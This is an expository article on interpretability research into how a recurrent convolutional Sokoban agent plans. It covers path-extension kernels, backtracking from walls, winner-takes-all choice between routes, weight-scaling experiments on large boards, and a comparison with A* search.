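The two highest scores are the weakest evidence about planning, because the next-action channels come just before the output and editing them is almost the same as overriding the move. The box channels are a better test, since a change there affects the move only through the player's path. The agent channels score lower because they steer the player only when it isn't pushing a box, and the team included situations in which it was.

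For boxes, the channels score only slightly higher than the probe. The margins of error, about two points each way, overlap, and the probe scores come from hard levels while the channel scores, as far as the paper specifies, come from medium ones. For the player, the channels' lead of 53.2% to 20.7% is too large for either the margins of error or the difference in levels to explain.

### Why reading a channel beats a probe

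The team's explanation is that a probe is trained only to predict. If one channel steers the agent and another tends to be active at the same time, both help with prediction, so the probe gives weight to both. An edit based on the probe then changes both channels.

Suppose channel A steers the move, channel B is only active alongside it, and the probe weights them equally, p = (1, 1). The smallest edit that raises the probe's score by 10 adds 5 to each channel. A then gets only half of the required change, and the other half goes to B, which has no effect on the move. Someone who knew that A was the steering channel would add all 10 to A. With 192 values, a much larger share of the edit can go to channels that don't steer, which may disturb whatever else those channels do. Strengthening the edit to compensate makes the disturbance worse, which fits the finding that strong edits caused random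 moves.

The 2024 paper already contained hints that individual channels were the right units. The team trained *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that re-describe activations as a small number of active features, hoping to find cleaner concepts than the channels offered. Every feature they could interpret already existed as a single channel. Single channels predicted the next move better than the autoencoder features, by an average of 5.9 points of F1, and a probe with access to all the channels did about as well as one channel alone. The 2026 paper calls the four channels used in this comparison, one per direction, pooled next action.

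This is convenient for researchers and may be largely due to the architecture. The gates in these layers act on each channel separately, which probably makes each channel more likely to develop its own function. In networks whose parts mix their values more freely, researchers often can't find a meaning for single units, so examining units one by one would reveal less.

### From the plan to a move

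At every step, the network has to turn a board of arrows into one move. It starts with the box channels, which hold the routes from boxes to targets. To push a box down, the player has to stand on the square above it and move down. One set of weights therefore copies the "box goes down" channel into an "agent goes down" channel and shifts it up by one square, which puts the player's arrow where the player has to stand. Path-lengthening weights like those used for the boxes also build the player's walk to the box in the agent channels. The agent channels then hold both the pushes and the walks between them.

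Next, the network selects the arrow at the player's own square, which is the one that applies now. It does this with the grid next-action channels, one for each direction, all in the third layer. These channels take their input from the agent channels, and some of their gates subtract the box channels from the agent channels. The subtraction cancels most of the planned pushes and leaves the walking moves and the next push. A signal marking the player's position, which appears at the first tick, strengthens whatever is at that square. The agent channels for each direction also suppress the next-action channels for the other three. By the second tick, the channel for the coming move is strongly active at the player's square.

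The third step spreads this answer over the board. The network takes the maximum of each next-action channel over all squares and feeds it into the matching pooled channel, which is active on every square by the last tick. The output network takes these channels as input and produces the move.

The output network has a separate weight for every channel at every square. If the signal appeared only where the player stands, the network would have to learn what it means separately for each position. Spreading the signal across the board lets the network read it from any square, wherever the player is.

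If this account of the last steps is right, the output network's 0.8 million weights should do very little. Taufeeque and colleagues had in effect tested this in 2024 by replacing the output network with a 135-parameter readout, which predicts the next move at each square from the third layer and then combines the predictions across the board. On medium levels, it chose the same move as the original in 77.9% of cases. That is far from a perfect copy, though the two may often disagree between equally good moves.

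The small readout works on a board of any size, so the team could also run the recurrent layers on levels that the original network couldn't take as input. Without retraining, the recurrent layers and the small readout solved 221 of 486 levels from outside Boxoban that fit the usual 10×10 grid, and 64 of 484 levels larger than 10×10 in both directions.

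## How a path is started and lengthened

Bush and colleagues saw in their decoded maps that routes grow outward from boxes and targets at the same time. Decoded maps can't show what makes a route grow, so Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the cause in the FAR.AI network's weights. The weights are the same on every board, so a rule found in them applies to every level, not just the ones the researchers examined.

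### One tick of one layer

Each recurrent layer computes its new values from three inputs: e, the encoder's output for the current board; h_below, the hidden state of the layer below; and h_prev, the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick. The bottom layer has nothing below it, so its h_below is the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick.

The layer has four *gates*, called i, j, f and o. Each one adds up the three inputs with its own weights:

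S = U∗e + V∗h_below + W∗h_prev + b

Here ∗ stands for convolution, U, V and W are sets of 3×3 kernels, and b is a constant for each channel. The formula leaves out two smaller inputs, the averages and maxima taken over the whole board and a sheet that marks the board's edge. From the four sums, the layer computes:

i = tanh(S_i), j = σ(S_j), f = σ(S_f), o = tanh(S_o)

c = f ⊙ c_prev + i ⊙ j

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

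tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, σ maps it to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two sheets square by square. The cell state c is the layer's memory, and c_prev is its value one tick earlier. Gate i computes candidate content, j sets how much of it enters the memory, f sets how much of the old memory stays, and o sets how much of the result reaches the hidden state h. Most networks of this type use σ for o, but this one uses tanh, so o can also reverse the sign of what it passes on.

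In a made-up example, one channel at one square has i = 0.8, f = 0.5, c_prev = 0.2 and o = 0.9. If j is 0.9, then c = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, and h is about 0.61. If j is 0.1, with the other values unchanged, c is 0.18 and h is about 0.16. A strong negative input to j can therefore keep an arrow out of a channel, which is how a planned "right" suppresses a later "down" on the same square.

An arrow could survive from one tick to the next either through c_prev or through W∗h_prev. The team's ablations point to the second way: the network solved nothing without h, but lost only 21% of its solve rate without the cell state and 2.7% without gate f. Ablating i, j or o also left no level solved. The team therefore treated the old memory's contribution as a constant, μ, the average of f times the average of c_prev:

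h ≈ o ⊙ tanh(μ + i ⊙ j)

This simplification allows the plan to be explained through the kernels in i, j and o. It is only an approximation, since a 21% loss isn't negligible. It also covers only what carries over from one game step to the next, because the values were replaced only at the first tick. Gate f does have one identified role, which is to build up the signal for the next move in the grid next-action channels.

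### Marking both ends

The encoder provides a path's starting point. It consists of two 4×4 convolutions with no tanh or σ between them, so it only multiplies and adds. Several such operations in a row are equivalent to one larger convolution. The two 4×4 kernels together cover 7×7 squares, and the 3×3 kernel U widens this to 9×9. Taufeeque and colleagues combined the three kernels into a single 9×9 filter for each gate of each channel, which acts directly on the colours of the image.

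The encoder's weights can't be interpreted on their own, because its 32 sheets have no fixed meaning. If the encoder mixed its sheets differently and U undid the mixing, the network would behave exactly as before. Only the combined filter has a definite interpretation, and it is easy to read because the player is green, boxes are brown and targets are red.

In the bottom layer's "box goes right" channels, the filters make a box raise the activation on squares to its right and a target raise it on squares to its left. The channels for the other three directions work the same way. One exception is a "right" channel whose filter starts paths only from the player and the box, not from the target.

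In the corridor with a box on square 2 and a target on square 8, suppose the filter marks two squares at each end. Squares 2 and 3 then have a "right" arrow because of the box, and squares 6 and 7 have one because of the target. Only squares 4 and 5 are still empty.

The filter adds up contributions from individual pixels, so it can't represent a condition such as "a target two squares to the right and no wall in between". It therefore can't test whether a marked square is a sensible place for a path. The gates can combine such facts because they multiply their results, but the start marks are rough guesses. A box on open floor will start paths in several directions at once, most of them useless.

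Every layer receives the encoder's output at every tick, so the network renews the start marks nine times per game step and doesn't have to keep the ends of a path in memory. Guez and colleagues included this direct connection in the original design as a minor improvement.

### Adding squares

To join the two ends, the network has to lengthen them. A "right" activation on square 3 means that a box will move from square 3 to square 4. If the box keeps going, it will also leave square 4 to the right, so a kernel can lengthen the path forward by copying each "right" activation one square to the right. Another kernel can lengthen the path backward by copying each activation one square to the left, because a box that leaves square 6 to the right probably arrived from square 5. Taufeeque and colleagues found separate kernels for forward and backward extension and called them *linear plan extension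 kernels*.

Each convolution can lengthen a path by at most one square. This can happen when an arrow passes from one layer to the next, and again when the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer. The network has nine layers of computation per game step, so a path can grow by up to nine squares at each end before the next move. The corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built for their own agent suggest a slower pace, about four squares of corridor for each extra thinking step.

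Most routes also have corners. *Turn plan extension kernels* connect the channels of different directions, so that an arrow in the "right" channel can produce one in the "down" channel. The same kernel can extend a path forward or backward. In forward extension, a box that leaves a square to the right arrives on the next square and may leave that one downward, so the "down" arrow belongs one square to the right. In backward extension, the box may have reached the first square from above, so the "down" arrow belongs one square up. A single 3×3 kernel can have positive weights in both positions.

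The turn weights are smaller than the linear ones, so a path tends to continue straight. With made-up weights of 0.9 for going straight and 0.3 for turning, a "right" arrow of strength 1 on square 4 produces "right" at 0.9 and "down" at 0.3 on square 5. The turn is present from the start, but it is weak and can take over only where the straight path fails. The ICLR slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describe the resulting order, in which paths first grow in straight lines, then add turns near walls or near squares that belong to a path in a perpendicular direction.

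One example is a small level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. By the second tick of the first game step, the start marks for both routes were visible. Over the next six ticks, the network extended them and settled on one of the two routes.

The individual kernels are much less tidy than this description. Each channel has 256 small kernels, because each of its four gates takes in 32 from the layer below and 32 from its own layer. When the team plotted all the kernels that connect "box goes down" channels to one another, many had the expected pattern, but most did not. The clean pattern appears in the average over many kernels, so it is a fair description of their combined effect, but the team can't identify a single kernel that lengthens paths downward on its own.

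Taufeeque and colleagues also computed this average for four more networks that they had trained from different random starts. They found the same forward and backward patterns in all of them, with weights close to zero in the other positions. The networks all have the same architecture, so this shows that training regularly produces these kernels in a DRC(3,3), but training a different architecture could produce different ones.

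### Stopping

Nothing in an extension kernel makes it stop extending a path. In the finished corridor path, squares 2 to 7 carry "right" arrows. The forward kernel would add another on square 8, the target, and the backward kernel would add one on square 1, behind the box. Both would be wrong, because a box should stay on its target and no box needs to leave square 1.

The network keeps a path from running past its ends by adding negative amounts there. Taufeeque and colleagues separated the contributions to gate o of one "box goes right" channel and found that the extension kernels spilled over at both ends of a finished path, but negative contributions from the encoder and the channels that mark targets cancelled the spillover. The player's paths similarly stop at boxes and at the player's own square.

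When a path runs into a wall, gate o becomes strongly negative on the wall square, which keeps the path from continuing through it. The same kernels that lengthen paths then carry the negative value back along the path, which is a form of backtracking.

This arrangement lets the network keep extending paths at every tick without filling the board with arrows. The kernels hold a general rule about movement, and the current image supplies the exceptions.

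### A partial transition model

For a single box, the extension kernels act much like a transition model. They take an arrow (a square and a direction) as input and output the box's next square, along with a prediction of where it will go from there. Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the kernels represent part of a transition model, because they encode how each action changes position.

In A*, the transition model takes the positions of the player and all the boxes and returns all their new positions. The kernels never produce such a set. They have no term for the player, although a box can move right only if the player can stand on its left. The network handles the player's route in other channels, which take the boxes' arrows as input. The kernels also have no term for how the board changes once another box has moved.

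The network can fail when it plans for each box separately. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues described a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target. They compared this failure to Sussman's anomaly, a classic planning problem in which a program that pursues its goals one at a time keeps undoing its own work. A path to that target works for each box alone, but a planner that tracked complete states would find the target already occupied.

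The team also treats the network's deletion of each arrow after the move as evidence for a transition model. This is weaker evidence than the kernels, because the network is responding to a change it can already observe, which doesn't require prediction.

An older comparison gives a rough idea of what this partial model can and can't do by itself. Guez and colleagues tested Value Iteration Networks, which have planning by local spread built in, with repeated convolutions that pass an estimate of value from each square to its neighbours. On a navigation task with a 32×32 grid, this network solved 80% of levels after a million training steps, while DRC(3,3) solved 30%. After ten million steps, the Value Iteration Network solved 97% and DRC(3,3) solved 99%. But on Sokoban, the Value Iteration Network reached only 56% after a billion steps, while the DRC reached 99%.

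In the navigation task, the player's square is the whole state, so a rule that links neighbouring squares is a complete transition model. Such a rule is incomplete in Sokoban, where the state also includes the positions of the boxes. The Value Iteration Network also had far fewer weights, which may account for part of the gap, but the result is consistent with the DRC needing more than its extension kernels to play well.

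### How far a path can reach

If each convolution multiplies an arrow's strength by some number, the length of a path depends heavily on whether that number is above or below 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a single weight of 0.9 extends the path along a long corridor. An arrow of strength 1 at the box gives 0.9 on the next square and 0.81 on the one after that. The strength falls to 0.35 after ten squares and 0.04 after thirty. Other signals on the same square could easily outweigh arrows that weak.

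The encoder renews the start mark at every tick, but the square thirty steps away still receives 0.04 however many ticks pass. The path stays too short because the mark fades as it spreads, not because it needs more time.

Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises it to 1.08. Without a limit, the arrow's strength would grow to 2.2 after ten squares and to 10 after thirty. The gates prevent this because tanh never exceeds 1. If each step is x → tanh(1.08x), the arrow settles at about 0.46, whether it starts weaker or stronger, and stays there however long the corridor is. With a weight of 0.9, it can settle only at zero.

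Training put little pressure on the network to avoid fading, because most paths on boards with 8×8 playable squares are short and the network builds them from both ends. A weight slightly below 1 would be good enough, and it would also make stray activations die out.

### Larger boards

To find out whether real paths fade in this way, the team needed boards larger than 10×10. The original output network can't run on them, so the team used its 135-parameter readout from 2024. The readout applies 32 weights for each of the four moves at every square. It also has one constant for each move and three numbers that set how to combine the results across the board. The team fitted it on 3,000 Boxoban levels. It chose the same move as the original output network 83% of the time on those levels, and about five percentage points less often on new ones.

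The three weights are 1.21 for the average over all squares, −0.06 for the maximum and 0.21 for the share of squares in favour. One would expect this pattern if the third layer marks the next move on every square, as the pooled next-action channels do.

With this readout the network solved 38 of 203 human-made levels that were too large in one dimension only. That is 19%, compared with 45% of the levels that fit a 10×10 grid and 13% of those that were too large in both dimensions. These figures don't isolate the effect of size, because human designers often use the extra room to make puzzles harder. The results for levels larger than 10×10, without thinking steps, vary widely from one collection to another:

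| Collection | Levels larger than 10×10 | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 19 | 73.7% |
| Simple Sokoban | 51 | 47.1% |
| Sokoban Jr. 2 | 40 | 45.0% |
| Microban | 17 | 5.9% |
| Howard's 1st set | 54 | 0% |
| Sokoban | 48 | 0% |

The largest levels the network solved measure 18×21 and 14×27, nearly four times the area of its training boards. The collections on which it solved nothing were also hard for the researchers, so most of the failures on large boards probably come from difficulty rather than size.

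The team also built *zig-zag* levels, in which the player pushes boxes from the left side of a square board to targets on the right, through vertical lanes that force the route up and down. The player has almost nothing to decide, so the difficulty comes from the length of the route. The network solved every such level up to 15×15, which has five lanes, and failed from 16×16 upward, no matter how many thinking steps it got. On the larger boards it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but didn't find the rest of the way.

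Six thinking steps repair many failures on medium levels, but extra thinking steps did not move the limit beyond 15×15. More steps should have moved it if the network had only needed more ticks to complete the longer route. A path that fades would produce this failure.

### Scaling the weights

The fading explanation also suggests that larger weights would help. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that carry hidden states from layer to layer and from tick to tick by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved the 16×16 zig-zag level and similar ones up to 25×25.

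The original network failed on a 40×40 version of a level in which the path from the target first runs into a dead end, because its plan faded and couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. With larger weights, the activations travelled further without fading, and the network solved the level. The agent was about halfway through after 100 game steps, while the median solution in its training is thirty moves.

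The paper is inconsistent about the size of this second change. For the 40×40 level, the main text gives a factor of 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows that the activations become chaotic at 1.4. The appendix is probably right, since it illustrates both settings and 1.2 also worked on the zig-zag levels. If so, the usable range above the original weights is narrow.

The one-weight illustration suggests why a factor of 1.4 might cause trouble. It would raise the weight from 0.9 to 1.26, so a stray activation of 0.01 would grow about tenfold over ten convolutions (slightly more than one game step), compared with roughly twofold at 1.08. Arrows that belong to no sensible route would soon be as strong as the real ones.

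Routes can be longer than 10 to 15 squares, though. The original network completes one through five lanes of a 15×15 board. Paths grow from both ends, and the player can start pushing before the middle is finished, which shortens what is left to plan. The fading limits how much of a route the network can maintain at one time.

These experiments are good evidence for the account of path extension. The team found the zig-zag failures in 2024 by testing the network, and its later analysis of the kernels led to a weight change that fixed many of them. The readout stayed the same, so the failures must have come mainly from the recurrent layers.

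But multiplying all the kernels between hidden states strengthens not only the extension kernels but also the negative signals from the target channels, the competition between directions and everything else that passes through those weights. The results therefore show that signals between hidden states were too weak to support long paths, but not that the linear extension kernels were the only ones that mattered. Scaling only the kernels that connect channels of the same direction would be a more precise test.

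## How bad paths are dropped and one path is chosen

The extension kernels lengthen every unblocked path, so they build many paths that a box can't follow to the end. They often also build several usable paths for the same box. Before the agent acts, the network has to drop the dead ends and choose one of the remaining paths. It does both with weights that connect the path channels to one another.

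### Backing out of a dead end

The kernels that lengthen a path also weaken it by carrying negative values along it. Suppose every square of a path has strength 0.5, the extension weight is 0.9, and the wall at the end has a value of −0.8. The last square receives −0.72 from the wall and falls to −0.22. It was adding 0.45 to the square behind it and now subtracts about 0.2, so the path collapses one square at a time, starting from its end.

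The network has forward and backward extension kernels, so a negative value at either end of a path can travel to the other end.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20×20 level, four times the area of the boards the network trained on. The path from the target grew backward until it reached a square they call D1. A box can enter D1 by moving down or by moving right, so the linear kernels added an arrow in the "box goes down" channels and the turn kernels added one in the "box goes right" channels. Because the linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, the "down" arrow was much stronger and suppressed the "right" arrow.

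The path continued up to D2, where it hit a wall. There it turned left and continued in a long-term "box goes right" channel, because a box that moves right must have come from the left. At D3 it hit a second wall.

On the wall square, gate o turned negative, as it generally does on wall squares. For example, with c at 0.5 and o at −0.9, the hidden state there is about −0.42, even though the content that reached the square was positive.

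The forward kernel then spread this value from D3 back toward D2, because in a "right" channel that kernel copies values one square to the right, where D2 lies. As the path weakened, so did the "down" arrow at D1. The "right" arrow at D1 could then grow, and the path that started from it met the one coming from the box.

The network had run into the wall by the second tick of the sixth game step. The ICLR slides by Taufeeque and colleagues show the correct route in place at the second tick of the tenth step, so undoing one dead end and building the alternative took twelve ticks, or four game steps. Thinking steps probably help partly because they leave time for such repairs before the first push.

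### Turning the wall positive

To check that the negative value caused the retreat, the team replaced the activations on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, so that −0.42 would become +0.42. The path no longer retreated, and the network tried to join the two halves of the route through the wall.

The edit alone made the plan ignore a wall that was still on the board. But it both removed a negative value and added a positive one, which the extension kernels would then spread. Setting the squares to zero instead would have shown the effect of removing the negative value alone.

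The team also ran the edit on transitions from 512 levels. They picked steps in which a planned square's activation fell by more than half, just after a neighbouring square's activation in the same channel had been negative. They then made the neighbour's activation positive and ran the step again. The edit succeeded if the planned square's activation did not fall at all. For example, if a planned square had fallen from 0.6 to 0.2 after its neighbour stood at −0.4, they would set the neighbour to +0.4, and the edit would succeed if the planned square stayed at 0.6 or higher.

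The edit succeeded in 85.1% of cases (±5.0 points) for long-term channels and 48.9% (±3.3 points) for short-term channels. The team thinks the gap arises because long-term channels hold plans for later in the game, which the network drops mainly through negative values that travel along the path. In short-term channels, negative values also come from competition between directions and from heuristics that prevent deadlocks, so a square can be dropped from the plan for reasons unrelated to its neighbour. They expect that filtering out such cases would raise the short-term figure.

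That is plausible, but it remains a prediction. The 85.1% is strong evidence that negative neighbours weaken long-term paths. It doesn't measure what share of all abandoned paths the network drops this way, because the test used only moments when a negative neighbour was already present. The test also measures activations on single squares, not whether the agent ends up with a better or worse plan.

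The mechanism depends on the balance between positive and negative values. Scaling up the network's weights too far stopped it from backtracking, presumably because the positive values had become too strong for a wall to cancel.

### Routes that fail without a wall in the way

Bush and colleagues found the same kind of revision using probes trained on their own agent. In five hand-made levels, they waited until after the first step, then added a wall that blocked a route the agent had already planned. In all five, the planned route changed within the next few steps to go around the wall. A new wall can produce negative values as soon as it appears on the board.

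In another five levels, the revision is harder to explain because the agent first planned a short route entirely over open floor, then replaced it with a longer one. In four of them, the player couldn't reach the square it needed to push the box from. In the fifth, pushing a box into a corridor would have cut the player off from another box and its target.

These cases have no wall in the box's path, so a negative value on a wall can't account for them. Some other part of the network has to detect that the player can't get behind the box, or that the push would close off part of the level, and then weaken the path. The deadlock heuristics that Taufeeque and colleagues mention may do this, but the team hasn't worked out how they operate.

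*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler, maze-solving network that also relies on negative values. A FAR.AI researcher studied it in February 2023, in work that led to the Sokoban project. The recurrent convolutional network learned from labelled solutions to 9×9 mazes, not from reward. On a 33×33 maze, it marked the start and goal with positive values and the dead ends with negative ones, and both spread along the corridors. At a junction, the spreading stopped until all the corridors but one had filled. The junction then became positive if any of the filled corridors had brought a positive value, and negative otherwise. At the end, only the path from start to goal remained positive.

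This is a standard maze-solving method called dead-end filling. The researcher inferred it from pictures of the network's output over 40 rounds, not from its weights, so the evidence is weaker than for Sokoban. The task is also easier in one important way, because these mazes have exactly one path between any two squares and removing the dead ends leaves only the solution. In Sokoban, a box can often reach its target by several routes.

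### Competition between directions

The network chooses a route by *winner-takes-all*, in which each candidate strengthens itself and weakens the others until only the strongest is still active. Neuroscientists model competition between neurons in the cortex the same way, and *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025) describes a circuit of this kind that amplifies even small differences between its inputs.

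In the Sokoban network, the candidates are the four directions in which a box could leave a square. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the kernels that connect the short-term box channels and found that each direction adds to itself and subtracts from the other three.

A made-up example shows how this settles a near tie. Two directions at one square have activations of 0.50 and 0.48. At every update, each keeps 1.5 times its own value and loses 1 times its rival's:

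new "down" = 1.5 × "down" − "right"

new "right" = 1.5 × "right" − "down"

| | "Down" | "Right" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.020 |
| After one update | 0.270 | 0.220 | 0.050 |
| After two updates | 0.185 | 0.060 | 0.125 |
| After three updates | 0.218 | −0.095 | 0.313 |

After three updates, "down" is at about 0.22 and "right" at about −0.10. Each update multiplies the difference between the two by 2.5 and halves their sum, so an initial lead of 0.02 soon grows larger than the sum, which makes the smaller value negative. Once "right" is negative, the extension kernels can carry that value along the losing route, as they do with a wall's value.

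The weights in the trained network are smaller, about 0.5 from a direction to itself and −0.2 to the others. With the same starting values, three updates using these weights give about 0.017 and 0.010. The larger value has gone from 4% ahead to 70% ahead, but both are almost zero. In the real network they don't vanish, because each direction has several channels that feed one another and the encoder renews the start marks at every tick. The gates also make the outcome more decisive than the weights alone would, since a strong enough negative input shuts gate j almost completely.

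The averaged weights also make "down" strengthen itself more than "right" does, so "down" wins when two routes are otherwise equal. For example, in the small level with two equally good routes, the network had settled on going down first by the last tick of the second game step.

The team then set the kernels between the "box goes down" and "box goes right" channels to zero. Both routes stayed active, and the network no longer settled on either. This edit directly tests the competition, but the turn kernels connect the same two sets of channels, so it should also remove the network's ability to extend a path around a corner. That loss would weaken both routes, so it can't explain why the losing one survived. The test used only one level, built to make the two routes as equal as possible.

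Only the short-term channels compete, so the long-term ones can keep a later move for the same square.

### What competition at a square can't settle

Winner-takes-all compares directions on the same square. Two parallel routes in neighbouring columns both have the direction "down" on their own squares, so this mechanism doesn't choose between them. The network makes some of that choice when it turns the boxes' routes into the player's. The weights that copy a "box goes down" channel into an "agent goes down" channel have the opposite sign at the two lower corners of the kernel, which the team says helps pick one of several parallel paths.

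Competition at a single square also wouldn't detect when two boxes are planned for the same target, because their routes usually reach it over different squares. Bush and colleagues show five levels in which their agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then sent one of them elsewhere. In one, the upper box could reach only that target, and the lower box's route changed after four or five ticks. The FAR.AI network sometimes fails to resolve the conflict, as in the level where it keeps trying to push two boxes onto one target.

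The competition helps explain how Taufeeque and colleagues could, in 2024, lock the network into one of two equally good walks by writing the player's arrows for a single step. If the player's directions compete as the boxes' directions do, a small change is enough to break the tie, and the winning direction then suppresses the other without further intervention.

The 2024 probes also failed to find rival plans held at the same time. The two routes in the small level did coexist, but only for a few ticks, and the probes would have been poorly suited to finding them. Their training data left out the first five steps of every game, and a probe that gives one answer per square can't show that two directions are active there.

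### When the competition appears in training

To find out when the network acquired this mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues used copies of the network saved during training to compare the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves with the average weight to the channels of other directions. They subtracted the second average from the first and normalised the result to run from −1 to +1. A positive score means that a direction supports itself more than it supports other directions, which competition requires. A negative score means the reverse, so the directions would tend to blend together.

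The score rose from −1 to +1 by about 19 million training steps, just under 1% of the 2 billion total. It measures the balance between the two averages, not their size, so a score of +1 doesn't mean the competition was already as strong as in the finished network.

The early scores are hard to interpret because the labels "down" and "right" come from the finished network. A channel that represents "box goes down" after 2 billion steps may have represented something else, or nothing, after 5 million, so the −1 could reflect channels that had not yet taken on their roles. The later +1 is easier to trust because the pattern then matches the one in the finished network.

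The competition was in place before 70 million training steps, the earliest point at which the team reports a strong benefit from thinking steps. This order fits the idea that extra ticks help by letting the network settle on a plan, but the benefit could have begun before 70 million steps.

The team looked for the same structure in four more networks trained from different random starts. They describe the result inconsistently. In one passage, they report the pattern in "most" of the networks, with connections between directions that are "negative or weaker", but in the figure's caption they attribute mutual inhibition to all of them.

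A weaker positive weight between rival directions would bring their values closer together instead of separating them. For example, with a weight of 0.5 from each direction to itself and +0.2 to its rival, values of 0.50 and 0.48 become 0.346 and 0.340 after one update. A network with weights like these would need some other way to choose a route.

### The first path to connect wins

Once a path from the box joins a path from the target, its activations become stronger, and a winner-takes-all mechanism removes the other candidate paths for that box. Taufeeque and colleagues inferred that the network keeps the path that connects first, rather than comparing the lengths of finished paths.

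The two rules usually agree. Suppose one route has 7 squares to mark and another has 13, and both grow from each end by one square per convolution. The shorter route is complete after four convolutions and the longer one after seven. A tick contains three convolutions, so the shorter route finishes a full tick earlier and can begin to suppress the other. Breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores all routes at the same speed, finds shortest paths for the same reason.

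To separate the effects of arrival time and length, the team built a level with a route of length 13 and a route of length 7, and wrote most of each route into the network's initial hidden state. In the first run, each route was missing two squares. The network extended both and picked the longer one, which had arrived with a higher activation. The team attributes the higher activation to the linear extension kernels. In the second run, the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, and the network picked the shorter.

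One missing square reversed the choice, but the network still took the longer route when it was six squares longer in total. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so six more pushes lose the agent at least 0.6. This penalty probably shaped the network during training, but the network learned from it a competition between routes that short ones usually win.

The experiment used a single level and began from a state that the researchers had written by hand. A network that builds its own plans from an empty memory will rarely have two routes of such different lengths at the same stage. Still, the experiment leads to specific predictions about normal play. Arrival time is a good substitute for length only if the routes start together and grow at the same rate. The turn kernels are weaker than the linear ones, so the network may choose a longer, straighter route over a short one with many corners.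 A completed route should also be hard to displace, even by a better one.

Bush and colleagues have some evidence on the last point from a separately trained agent. In five levels, they removed a wall mid-game, which opened a shorter route for one of the boxes. The planned route changed in three levels and stayed the same in two. They suggest that the agent may represent some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives. Winner-takes-all could keep the old route in place even if the agent doesn't represent routes as complete, because a route that has already connected would suppress a new one before it could grow.

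The timing also fits this. Both walls that vanished after the first step led to a new plan, as did one of the two that vanished after the second step, but the one that vanished after the third step did not. However, both of the earliest removals also opened a straight route to the target, which the linear kernels would favour at any time, so we can't tell from these five levels whether the timing or the shape of the new route mattered.

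## How closely the mechanism matches known search algorithms

The network starts paths at boxes and targets, lengthens them, drops the blocked ones and keeps one route per box. Many procedures can sound like search when summarized this loosely. A stricter comparison takes the four parts of a search algorithm one at a time and compares the network with the A* solver that the FAR.AI team wrote for the same levels.

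| Part | A* solver | Network | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | positions of the player and all boxes, for every board it explores | the current board, plus arrows for box and player routes | poor |
| Transition model | returns the complete next board after any move | lengthens a route by one square and suppresses moves into walls | partial |
| Rule for what to expand | the board with the lowest moves made plus estimated moves left | all active paths at once, straight before turning, with a partly unexplained lean toward boxes and targets | partial |
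| Value function | number of moves | strength of the activations, which selects a route but ignores the penalty per step | partial |

### States

Four identical boxes and a player can be arranged on an open 8×8 board in about 38 million ways. Walls rule out many of these positions, and A* visits only some of the rest, but it records each position it visits separately, so it has the exact location of every box at every step of a plan.

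The network has no such record. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret a high activation in a path channel to mean that if a box is on a given square, the player will push it in a given direction. The activation doesn't identify the box or give the positions of the other boxes at that moment. There are only 256 combinations of square and direction, so this is a far smaller problem than searching through board positions.

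A textbook bidirectional search of Sokoban would work backward from solved boards by pulling boxes off their targets, and its two halves would meet only on a board that both had reached. In the network, two halves meet when the arrows for one box line up, without any check that the player can carry out all four routes in some order.

Still, the boxes affect one another's routes. In some levels, Bush and colleagues' agent planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. They take this as evidence that the agent had learned that a target holds only one box. The network also receives the real board again after every move, so it can correct a plan that overlooked a conflict if it hasn't yet made the bad push.

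### Transition model

The same weights in an extension kernel encode both a physical rule and a preference. The rule is that a box pushed right lands on the next square to the right, and the preference is for the box to keep moving right from there. In A*, the two are separate, so programmers could replace the estimate of remaining moves without changing the pushing rule.

The kernels also treat illegal moves differently from A*, which never generates a push into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues write only that the kernels strongly bias plans toward valid moves, and a large enough positive signal can overcome that bias. When they made the activations on wall squares positive, the planned route went through the wall.

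Bush and colleagues use "implicit" world model in a weaker sense, meaning that the agent's memory has one place for each square of the board, where it can represent future moves and their effects on the boxes. A map of predicted moves could do this without any rule for computing the result of a move. The kernels supply such a rule, but only for one box at a time.

### What to expand next

A* keeps a list of boards it has found and expands them one at a time. The network has no such list, because each convolution lengthens every active path. On the 20×20 level, paths had grown 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by the fourth tick, after twelve layers of computation.

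The order still matters within a single route. On that same level, the network followed the straight branch until that branch failed and only then took the turn, as in depth-first search, which follows one option to its end before trying the next. The network searches in parallel across boxes and from both ends, but often one branch at a time where a path forks.

Taufeeque and colleagues' list of expansion rules includes the *move ordering* of chess programs such as Stockfish, which first try the moves most likely to be good so that they can skip others later. Preferring straight paths to turns is similar. This fixed preference works on most boards and doesn't depend on how promising a particular path is.

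A* also directs its search by estimating the distance to the nearest target. The team found that the network's paths similarly tend to grow toward boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. They don't know how the network does this.

### Value

A* values a route with a single number, a count of moves. In the network, each square has its own activation, which neighbouring squares raise or lower through the extension kernels, and the strength of a path is the levels at which these activations settle. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the result as an equilibrium, in contrast to a value that a program assigns to a variable.

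These strengths act partly as a value function, since they determine which routes the network drops and which it keeps. But they don't track the training reward. On a typical 30-move solution, six extra moves would lower the discounted return by about 0.9, mostly because the final bonus arrives later. According to the team, the path activations don't capture a plan's length at all, and the network favours short routes only because they usually connect first.

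The critic, however, does reflect length. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the critic's output from a layer's activations. The probes explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that output, depending on the layer, and still explained 95.2% to 99.5% when given only each channel's average over the board. Averaging removes the positions of the arrows but keeps roughly how many there are, so the team thinks the probes were counting the squares the player would step on. In 2025, they suggested that the critic does the same.

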